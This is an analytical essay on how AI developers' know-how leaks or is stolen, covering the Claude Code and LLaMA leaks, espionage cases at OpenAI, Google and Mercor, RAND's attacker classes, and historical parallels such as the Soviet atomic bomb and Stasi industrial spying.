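Anthropic could not take the code back, because people had copied it more than 40,000 times on the code-sharing site GitHub before the company got it removed, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic's takedown requests blocked about 8,100 copies and adaptations, but the company then narrowed them to just under a hundred, according to heise's *Claude Code Leak*. By then a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of the harness in another programming language. Jin's version, Claw-Code, became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Its creators say it contains none of Anthropic's files, and whether such a rewrite infringes copyright is unsettled. AI tools had reduced the work of adapting half a million lines of another company's code to hours.

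It is less clear how much rivals gained. Axios called the code "a free engineering education" but noted that outside developers had already reverse-engineered much of the tool. By July, rivals were imitating Claude Code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding tools, using a circulated copy of Claude Code, and examined how eight of them had changed since April. OpenAI's Codex had adopted, word for word, Claude Code's names for its hooks, the points at which users can insert their own commands. Another tool could now read Claude Code's plug-ins. Anthropic documents both features for its customers, though, so rivals could have copied them without the leak.

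The same comparison is a reason to think the leaked code was worth less than its length suggests. One of the eleven tools has a harness of about 100 lines, and its developers report results on a standard programming test in the same range as those of tools a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because the developers used different models on different dates, but it suggests that most of the ability to solve programming problems lies in the model, which did not leak. The rest of a large harness provides features such as safety controls, error recovery and ways to lower running costs, and a competitor could save engineering time by studying how Anthropic built these features.

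### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Within days, programmers had the smallest version running on ordinary laptops.

Unlike the Claude Code leak, the LLaMA leak gave outsiders a finished model, but it did little to help Meta's strongest competitors. OpenAI released the far more capable GPT-4 the same month, and Meta had already described LLaMA's training in a paper. Meta had also sent the file to many people outside the company, so a leak was likely. In July 2023, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

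### How much there is to leak

Neither accident revealed a secret method for training frontier models. People in the field disagree about how many such secrets exist and how well companies keep them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading American companies were developing breakthroughs equivalent to 10 to 100 times more computing power, and guarding them no better than an ordinary startup. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that a spy could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows" to learn them. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

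Shlegeris doubts that the companies have much secret technique. His median guess is that he would need to see public information and rumor from 2.5 months in the future to be as well informed as an employee of a leading AI company is now. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer. He considers algorithms and model design the least important part of what insiders know. As evidence, he cites models whose weights anyone can download, which are not far behind the best closed models even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. He concedes that these developers probably trained their models partly on other models' answers, so their techniques may be further behind than their models appear.

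His estimate is weaker evidence that companies have few important secrets than it first seems. He asked what would help him make AI safer, and a competitor trying to build a better model might value the same access much more. He also compared employees with an outsider who already hears a lot of gossip. An insider's advantage of only 2.5 months could therefore mean that companies have few secrets or, as Aschenbrenner claimed, that they have many and leak them quickly.

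The history of individual secrets is better evidence. OpenAI was far along with its first reasoning model by November 2023 but did not release it until September 2024. Shlegeris says he has heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method, which was to train a model by reinforcement learning on its own written-out reasoning. This was the kind of secret Aschenbrenner had in mind, short enough to explain at a party, yet it seems to have stayed secret for most of a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's launch. Rivals may have seen that the approach worked and then developed it themselves, which fits that timing at least as well as a leak does.

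The Chinchilla scaling laws may also have leaked. They show how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. Google's DeepMind published them in 2022, but Shlegeris writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them. Those people may have heard about the laws from colleagues at DeepMind or discovered them independently. One reader replied to his post that companies had kept many trade secrets from public research, and that much more know-how flows between the companies than from them to open-source developers. If so, talk and job moves narrow the gaps between frontier developers but do little to help others catch up.

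Aschenbrenner himself gave a reason to doubt that secrets must leak just because they are quick to explain. Employees of quantitative trading firms told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could eliminate their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. But many of these firms are in New York or Chicago, where they can pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, and California doesn't let AI companies do this. He also thought that only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough. His evidence that leaks happen was mostly rumor and personal observation, and no public case since shows a decisive technique reaching China through loose talk. Such a leak would rarely leave a trace, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence against him.

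The two men disagree less about the future. Aschenbrenner granted that companies had published nearly everything until shortly before he wrote, and he expected the most important secrets to come later. Shlegeris expects insiders' advantage to shrink at first, as competition forces companies to release models soon after training them. If one company then pulls ahead because AI is speeding up its research, it could delay its releases, and he thinks the gossip might dry up as well. Leaks would then slow down at a time when each month of secrecy was more valuable.

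## Espionage against AI developers

If informal talk between companies stops, a rival that still wants the leader's secrets has to steal them. Governments want AI for military and economic reasons, and can spend years on one target. Criminal groups steal data to sell it or to extort money from its owner. Some employees steal secrets on their own initiative, to start a company or get a better job.

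The broad methods of spying on AI developers are old. A government or competitor can recruit someone who already works for a developer, or get its own person hired. Hackers can break into the developer's network, or into the network of a supplier or contractor with weaker security. Spies can also listen to conversations, in person or with a hidden device. A serious operation usually combines several of these methods.

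### RAND's five classes of attacker

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI research and security for their RAND study. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. The study sorts attackers into five classes by the staff, time and budget of their operations. RAND first drew up these classes for an earlier report on protecting model weights.

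| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
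| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND puts employees and criminal groups in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment. An employee has far less money and skill than a criminal group but already has access. The leading states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year but only a handful of class 5 operations, so a frontier developer could easily be the target of a class 4 operation even if no state has made it a top priority.

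The researchers then listed 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting at an insight. Ten are ways into computer systems, such as exploiting a software flaw or using somebody's password. Nine involve surveillance or indirect access to networks, and another nine involve physical access to equipment. Seven work through people, including bribery, blackmail, planted job applicants and drawing secrets out in conversation. Five exploit AI systems or the software around them, and four go through suppliers. Six of the 44, such as reading a colleague's screen, are new in this study, mostly because people can hear, see or remember an insight but not a file of weights.

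The participants rated the human routes as highly feasible for attackers of every class, including amateurs, and made them their highest priority. They also thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or tampered open-source software. These attacks work mainly because of the defender's mistakes. The participants considered tampering with hardware before it reaches the developer much harder for the two lowest classes of attacker.

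These ratings come from experts' yes-or-no answers about whether each kind of attack was feasible. RAND converted the totals into a score from 1 to 5. A high score means that most of the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that they thought it usually succeeds. RAND's human routes also include careless talk and what former employees remember, so some of what worried the experts doesn't require a spy.

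### OpenAI's internal messages

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

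Nobody has publicly named the hacker, explained how OpenAI noticed the intrusion or identified a rival that gained from it. The loss could still have been serious, because OpenAI was about to release GPT-4 and its engineers were presumably discussing techniques that competitors did not have, some of which could be described in a forum post. Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI after the intrusion, later wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security.

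### Linwei Ding and Google's data centers

The Ding case is much better documented because it went to trial. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to trial evidence summarized in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models, and some covered Google's chips.

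During this time Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. He later founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, while still working for Google. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

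Google caught Ding largely because he had promoted Zhisuan publicly. According to the 2024 indictment, the company learned in late December 2023 that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, and it then searched his network activity records. The Wire China reports that Google told the FBI within days and that agents searched his home on January 6, 2024. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense official, told the magazine that other cases have similar features but that Ding was unusually blatant. Even so, Google discovered the uploads about nineteen months after they began, and it might never have looked if he had stayed out of public view.

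In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026). In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities of MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment group. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

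Nobody has publicly shown that Zhisuan or any other company built anything with the documents. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used them, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge's view of the theft was fairly similar, and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the description "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The sanctions don't establish that anyone profited, because the US law behind them covers people who engage in a significant theft of trade secrets as well as those who benefit from one.

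### The breach at Mercor

Hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor in 2026 without having to enter any AI developer's network. Mercor supplies several leading developers, so a single break-in could expose the data and methods of all of them.

Mercor told TechCrunch that the breach was connected to LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to link their software to AI models. Attackers had inserted malicious code into it. Programmers found and removed the code within hours, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. A group calling itself Lapsus$ then claimed to have Mercor's data and offered it for sale. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated.

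The stolen data is less valuable to a rival developer than its size suggests. The sellers said that about three of the four terabytes were video and other files and nearly one was source code, though Toner considers much of the data useful for training. Because the data was offered for sale, a developer could have obtained it without hacking anyone, perhaps through a middleman. No buyer is publicly known, and no developer is known to have trained a model on the data.

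### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI security team sweeping a conference room found a recording device in a port on the back of a television. OpenAI called the FBI, which on October 9 arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked for the company since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he installed the device about two days before the sweep. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized to attend those discussions.

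The evidence linking Alfozan to the recorder seems fairly strong, though no court has tested it at trial. OpenAI removed the recorder and put a camera in the room. The FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Investigators also say he left a bag in another room containing his identification and a similar recorder. He faces one charge of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with economic espionage or theft of trade secrets.

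The account of what he took has grown since the arrest. OpenAI said in October that it saw no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. By late November, prosecutors were alleging that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They also say that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, many of which may contain trade secrets, along with AI-made transcripts that he had sorted by date and content. If this is true, the sweep found one device quickly, but a lot of earlier recording went unnoticed.

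It is less clear whom he was recording for, if anyone. Prosecutors point to his messages with a member of the Saudi royal family and officials of a Saudi ministry. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), the royal contact wrote to him in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he agreed. Such messages would fit either the recruitment of a spy or an ordinary attempt to bring a talented engineer home. Prosecutors have not publicly shown that he passed any recording to the Saudi government or a company. As of October, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that anything had leaked, according to Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026).

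Judge Alex Tse first ordered the former OpenAI engineer to stay in jail because he might flee, citing the Saudi government's offer to pay much of his bail and its purchase of one-way tickets home for his wife and child. On November 24, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

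Alfozan's lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors answered that nobody should assume their investigation was complete. The day after Tse's decision, they asked for him to be returned to jail, and the court scheduled a hearing for December 3.

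### Job applicants with false names

Alfozan apparently joined OpenAI under his own name, but Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that states and competitors could pressure people after it hires them.

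Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about pressure on staff is weak evidence that anyone has tried it. The statement about false identities is stronger because it describes something that has already happened. It is unclear from the statement who these applicants were, whether any were hired and whether they were after secrets. North Korean workers have used false identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of American companies, mostly for the salaries, though some have also stolen data.

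### Why nobody can read the rate of spying off these cases

The model of a leader's lead needs a rate at which spies obtain secrets, and the earlier example used an invented 0.2 a year. The four public cases in about four years can't reliably supply that rate, because something has usually gone wrong for the spy when a case becomes public. A spy who succeeds completely leaves the victim with no reason to investigate.

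If spies carry out n successful thefts a year and each has a probability d of becoming public, the public learns of n × d thefts a year on average. An average of one public theft a year would imply two thefts in total if d is 50%, 20 if it is 5%, and 100 if it is 1%. The public cases aren't enough to calculate d, which also depends on how many thefts stayed hidden.

No rival is known to have gained in any of the four cases, so if success means that a rival benefited, the public count from 2023 to 2026 is zero. If events occur at random and none is observed in T years, the rate of observed events is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/T a year. Over four years, that limit is 0.75 a year. The upper limit on the real rate is therefore 0.75 successes a year if all of them become public, and 15 a year if one in twenty does. If the share that becomes public could be anything, there is no upper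 limit.

The model uses the chance per year that any particular secret gets out. Even a correct count of thefts would not give this chance, because one intruder might copy a forum containing hundreds of techniques while another might get only a recording of a meeting with no technical content.

Public cases are also an unrepresentative sample of thefts. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year, and it came out only because people told a newspaper about it. Governments also have reasons to stay silent, since revealing that they have found a spy can reveal how they found him. Prosecutors need someone they can arrest, which usually rules out a hacker in a foreign intelligence agency but not an engineer living in California, so court records probably overstate the share of spying that insiders do.

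Known cases can also exaggerate the problem. Three of the four came to a head in 2026, but developers and the FBI were looking harder by then, and a more thorough search finds more spies even if their number stays the same. Some cases turn out to differ from what prosecutors first alleged. Ding's case could be counted as proof of spying for the Chinese government in January, but no longer in August.

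Someone with access to secret records could better estimate the number of spies at an AI developer. Suppose the developer's security team and an intelligence agency search independently, each finds ten spies, and five of these are the same people. Each found half of the spies the other found, which suggests that there are about 20 in all and that five remain undetected. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The estimate would probably be too low, because a spy skilled enough to evade one search is more likely to evade the other. No developer or government has published the figures needed for this calculation.

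### Are the companies already penetrated?

Some well-informed people think spies are already stealing a great deal of AI know-how. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in March 2024 that he assumed China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious in a public talk a year later, saying that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code, and that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding.

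Neither man offered evidence. Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, was mocking the idea that developers could guard their technology like atomic secrets, and Amodei was arguing for more help from the government. But Amodei is better placed than almost anyone to know of espionage attempts against a frontier developer, and he might be unable to discuss them. His version is also plausible because the RAND experts thought a determined state could use many of the routes on the list.

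If a rival copied everything each night, as Andreessen's claim implies, a new secret would last about twelve hours on average. A leader that finds 30% of its new ideas itself would have a lead of less than four hours, not counting the time the rival needed to put the ideas to use. Any larger gap would have to come from differences in chips, data and skill. In the earlier example, with no spying, the lead was 4.5 months. The public cases don't rule out either extreme.

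There is some indirect evidence against wholesale theft of finished models. American developers accuse Chinese competitors of opening large numbers of accounts under false names to train on the American models' answers. A company that had the weights would have little need to do this. No stolen copy of a leading closed model has turned up in a competitor's product. But this is only weak evidence against theft of algorithmic insights, which a rival could build into its own models without leaving an obvious trace, or against theft by governments. An intelligence agency with stolen weights might keep them from its own country's companies, since every additional user would make discovery more likely.

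## What stolen know-how is worth to the rival who gets it

A rival that has stolen a secret still has to put it to use. Its experts must understand the material, check that it is genuine and complete, adapt it to their own equipment, and build and test the result. Each step takes time and can fail. This time adds to the leader's lead, and in the most famous theft of the twentieth century it accounted for the entire lead.

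### The Soviet atomic bomb

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* by MacKenzie and Spinardi. The United States first tested that design on July 16, so Fuchs leaked it about a month before anyone knew it would work. The Soviet Union tested its copy on August 29, 1949, having spent the entire four-year American lead turning the description into a bomb.

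Fuchs was one of several spies. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts the total they handed over at about 10,000 pages. The pages covered ways of separating uranium isotopes, plans of the Oak Ridge uranium plant and data on plutonium. The spies also delivered a few physical samples.

Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the project, cites estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. If so, spying cut the American lead from six or seven years to four. Michael Gordin considers it an open question whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, likewise said his people "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" as the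 Americans (quoted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*).

Khariton had some reason to stress his own team's work, and checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. A saving of two or three years is therefore a better guess than none, though it is a historian's judgment rather than a calculation. Not all of that saving came from spies. Days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of its bomb project, and Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve.

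Even Gordin accepts that the stolen papers spared the Soviets a lot of uncertainty. Two spies supplied the design, which reassured the Soviets that it was not American disinformation. Khariton's team was already working on its own bomb but thought a copy would be safer, and the project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. The team could also try fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

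The stolen design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore. The Western allies had cornered the world's supply, which made a uranium bomb slow and expensive for anyone else to build. The design used plutonium, which could be made from poorer ore.

A few years made a political difference. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening.

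### East German factories

The bomb is a single case, and nobody can observe how it would have gone without the spies. The records of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, come closer to an experiment. They include a database of nearly 190,000 scientific and technical reports from informants in the West. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to measure what the spying was worth to East German industry.

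They sorted the reports into 16 industries by keyword. For each industry, they compared the number of reports received over three years, relative to the industry's output, with the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three years. Productivity here means how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. They also adjusted for each country's own patents and how far behind the East German industry was at the start.

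ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) gives the main estimate, that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of reports from East German spies, a large but not unusual difference, narrowed the country's productivity gap with West Germany by 7.3 percentage points. Glitz and Meyersson calculate that without any spying, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's by the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

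The Stasi may have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. In an earlier draft with the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) tested this in two ways. They counted only the flow of information they could attribute to informants already active in 1970, and they examined what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. The estimated effect grew in both tests. The reports also had no clear relationship with the gaps between West Germany and 18 other countries, which never saw the stolen material. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its size is less certain, since the draft estimated the loss without spying at about 6%, less than half the published figure.

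East German industries gained most where they were already close to the West, apparently because engineers who could nearly make a product themselves knew how to use a stolen document about it. The draft divides the observations into four groups by the size of the initial gap. A given flow of reports narrowed the gap about six times as much in the closest group as in the third closest, and had no statistically significant effect in the group furthest behind.

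Most of the material was of little use. Stasi evaluators rated 2.8% of the reports they graded "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect per report, while reports of average value had no measurable effect. The grades were imperfect, since reports with low grades also seemed to help.

About two-thirds of the reports concerned computers and electronics, yet the gap in that industry widened. West German productivity was 376% higher in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. The draft estimates that it would have been 562% higher without spying. That is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that reports helped electronics as much as they helped the average industry, and electronics was far behind.

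In 1986 the head of the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 informants delivered information on how to manufacture it. East Germany presented its own version that year but made only small quantities. According to the DDR Museum in Berlin, each chip would have cost 100 times as much as the one Toshiba had been mass-producing for two years. By then Western companies were developing a 4-megabit chip (Marotz, 2021, *On the way to world class*).

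Stealing technology cost East Germany far less than its own microelectronics research. The last head of its foreign intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that the service's yearly operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. According to a museum, the country spent billions on microelectronics research.

Spying also had a less visible drawback, because industries that received more stolen information went on to file fewer patents of their own. "It's not a strategy to become a world leader," Meyersson told *Science*, in a passage that OODA Loop quotes. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the same files, goes further and considers the program a failure, partly because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that research needs. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success. Both can be right, since the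 spying helped East Germany keep up but not get ahead. The drop in patents also complicates Gan's model, in which a follower's own research is independent of the know-how it gets from the leader. If theft crowds out research, a follower that has relied on stolen know-how will slow down more than the model predicts once the leader improves its security.

### Machines without the people who run them

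Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by law. From 1719 it barred artisans from leaving to work abroad, and from 1774 it banned the export of textile machinery. Parliament repealed the first ban in 1824 and the second in 1843. By then, several countries had textile industries built on British methods.

The laws failed largely because a worker could leave with the designs in his head. Samuel Slater had apprenticed in a mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines, and he sailed to America in 1789 without revealing his trade. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had already bought spinning machines modeled on British ones, but nobody there could make them work well. Slater rebuilt them, and by the end of 1790 the mill was spinning cotton. Besides equipment, American agents in Britain sought skilled workers who could run and maintain the machines, according to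 the historian Doron Ben-Atar, whom Glitz and Meyersson quote.

Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so the Americans were about 19 years behind in spinning. In weaving, Francis Cabot Lowell toured British factories from 1810 to 1812 and had a power loom working in Massachusetts by 1814, roughly a decade after practical power looms came into use in Britain. These figures are upper limits on how long the bans delayed the Americans. A war of independence and a shortage of capital also held them back, and nobody can say how much of the delay the bans caused.

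Brown's machines were nearly useless until someone who knew how to run them arrived. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons also depend on such tacit knowledge, and that a rival who has only documents must largely reinvent it.

A rival who obtains a design may still need years to use it, as Britain's atomic bomb project suggests. More than twenty members of the British team had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the American design. Building the bomb still took them five years, longer than the original project. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, and they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

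The United States had the same trouble at home. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis describes how the Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, failed in its first two tests despite having access to everything Los Alamos had written down. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore had chosen new materials and designs, so its ambition explains part of the failure.

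MacKenzie concedes other weaknesses in the argument. Most of these programs had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb, so their length doesn't show how long the design alone would have taken. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had. As far as anyone knows, every other country's first test succeeded. This record fits Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program slower and more expensive but rarely stops it.

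Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli extended the argument to conventional weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argued that weapons have become so complex that a copier now needs a very broad base of skills and industry to make much use of stolen designs. Germany built its own equivalents of Britain's Dreadnought battleship within a few years before the First World War, but China spent far longer trying to match the American F-22 fighter, even with the help of hacking.

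### Skill built into software

Tacit knowledge can sometimes be built into tools. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but today laboratories buy a machine that does it. MacKenzie calls this "black boxing", and it is the main reason to expect AI know-how to spread more easily than bomb designs did.

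Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear bomb before 1991 tested the idea. It bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software, mostly from Western companies, but still had no bomb after about fifteen years. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had destroyed its planned source of plutonium, but inspectors also found that it lacked skilled people. The equipment reduced the skill its staff needed, but they still didn't have enough.

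Stolen model weights contain far more of the developer's know-how than a stolen bomb design does. Training a leading model takes great skill, but the finished file holds the result, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. A country that stole a bomb design still had to cast its own explosives and machine its own metal. Stolen training code falls between weights and bomb designs. It records thousands of choices that its developers might never have thought to explain, and a thief can test it within hours or days, whereas a bomb designer might wait years. But it may run badly on different chips, and it doesn't show why the developers made those choices.

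A thief who wants to build the next model needs "research taste", the sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes it as a kind of tacit knowledge that spies can't easily pass on. The nuclear weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed similarly insisted that their simulation programs, which were up to a million lines long, did not replace human judgment. The designers may have been defending their jobs, or nuclear testing, but computer specialists at the same laboratories did not contradict them.

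The reply about software is therefore strongest for weights and weakest for an idea alone, unless AI tools can supply the skill the thief lacks.

### What an AI thief still needs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute modern AI largely to three inputs: computing power, data and algorithms. A stolen insight supplies part of one of them. Stolen weights are the product of all three. What remains for the thief to find is roughly as follows:

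| Still needed | After stealing weights | After stealing an insight |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A few servers to run the model, vastly more to serve millions of customers | Enough to test the insight and then train a model with it |
| Data | None to run the model, some to adapt it | Usually a full set of training data |
| Engineers | A small team that can operate large models | A research team that can fit the insight into its own methods |
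| Time before first use | Days | Weeks to many months |

Running a stolen model takes far less hardware than training one. If the weights take up three terabytes, they fit on 22 Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Three standard servers hold 24 of these chips, and a government, a large company or a well-funded criminal group could afford them. Training a comparable model would take tens of thousands of such chips for months.

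The value of a stolen insight depends much more on who gets it. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and a secret training recipe that makes each unit go four times as far. Its model is then as good as one trained with 400 units using publicly known methods. A spy sells the recipe to two rivals, one with 80 units and one with 2. Each must spend one unit checking the recipe and adapting it to its own chips. Anyone can also download a free model that took the equivalent of 40 units to train.

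| | Well-equipped rival | Poor rival |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 80 | 2 |
| Own model without the recipe | 80 | 2 |
| Own model with the recipe | 316 | 4 |
| Free model it could use instead | 40 | 40 |

The well-equipped rival rises from a fifth of the leader's level to nearly four-fifths. The poor rival doubles the strength of its own model but still has no reason to use it, because the free one is ten times stronger. It could use parts of the recipe to improve the free model, but if the recipe concerns the main training run, most of it would be wasted. This resembles the East German result, in which stolen reports most helped the industries that were already nearly level.

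Stolen weights would reverse the order, with the poor rival gaining more. Both rivals would have a model worth 400 units, which is five times what the well-equipped one could build and ten times what the poor one could download. The advantage would fade as the leader released better models, and only the well-equipped rival could use what it learned from the weights to train a successor.

For a rival with good engineers and plenty of data but too few chips, a training method that saves computing power is worth as much as a delivery of chips, just as the plutonium design made up for the Soviet Union's lack of good uranium ore. Chinese developers are in roughly this position because the United States restricts their access to the best chips. Controls on chips and information therefore support each other, and a leak of efficient training methods weakens both.

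The value of stolen ideas also depends on what drives progress in AI. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that if developers advance mainly by training larger models with known techniques, there may be no secret as decisive as the design of the nuclear bomb. Spies could still benefit from engineering details, since enlarging a model successfully takes a lot of adjustment. The RAND researchers cite a figure that computing needs halve every eight months, which suggests that techniques matter too, though the figure combines published and secret improvements.

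Rivals with different skills and equipment trail the leader by different amounts, even if its secrets reach them all on the same day. In the earlier example, a rival that needs three months to put an idea to use is 4.5 months behind, and one that needs a year is 7.2 months behind.

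## Papers, open weights and products: what they reveal and why developers release them

A rival that learns from a published paper avoids much of the trouble of using stolen documents. Soviet scientists had to check whether their spies' reports were genuine and complete, whereas researchers usually write papers to be understood. Developers also disclose know-how voluntarily when they release model weights and sell products, and a competitor learns something different from each.

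### What a rival can learn from each

A paper or technical report describes a method. The best ones also describe failed attempts, knowledge that otherwise spreads mainly when people change jobs. A rival with enough chips and engineers can start testing the method the day it is published. But the authors choose what to include, and readers may not notice that an important setting is missing until they fail to reproduce the results.

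Open weights reveal a model's architecture. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's R1 can see that it is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, whereas outsiders had to rely on an unconfirmed newsletter report for the size of GPT-4. Other developers can also build on the weights. DeepSeek made the six smaller reasoning models it released with R1 by further training open-weight models from two competitors, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A download normally doesn't include the training data or the training code, so it helps a rival adapt the model more than it helps them build a better one.

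A product on sale proves that something is possible, and details such as its speed give clues about the design. To write each token (a word or part of a word), the chips must read all the model's active weights from memory. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second for a customer, and a rival guesses that it runs on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which can together read about 38 terabytes a second. The chips can read at most 0.38 terabytes per token, so the model has no more than about 380 billion active weights if each takes one byte. The estimate is wrong if the developer uses more chips, or if a small model drafts several tokens at once for the large one to check.

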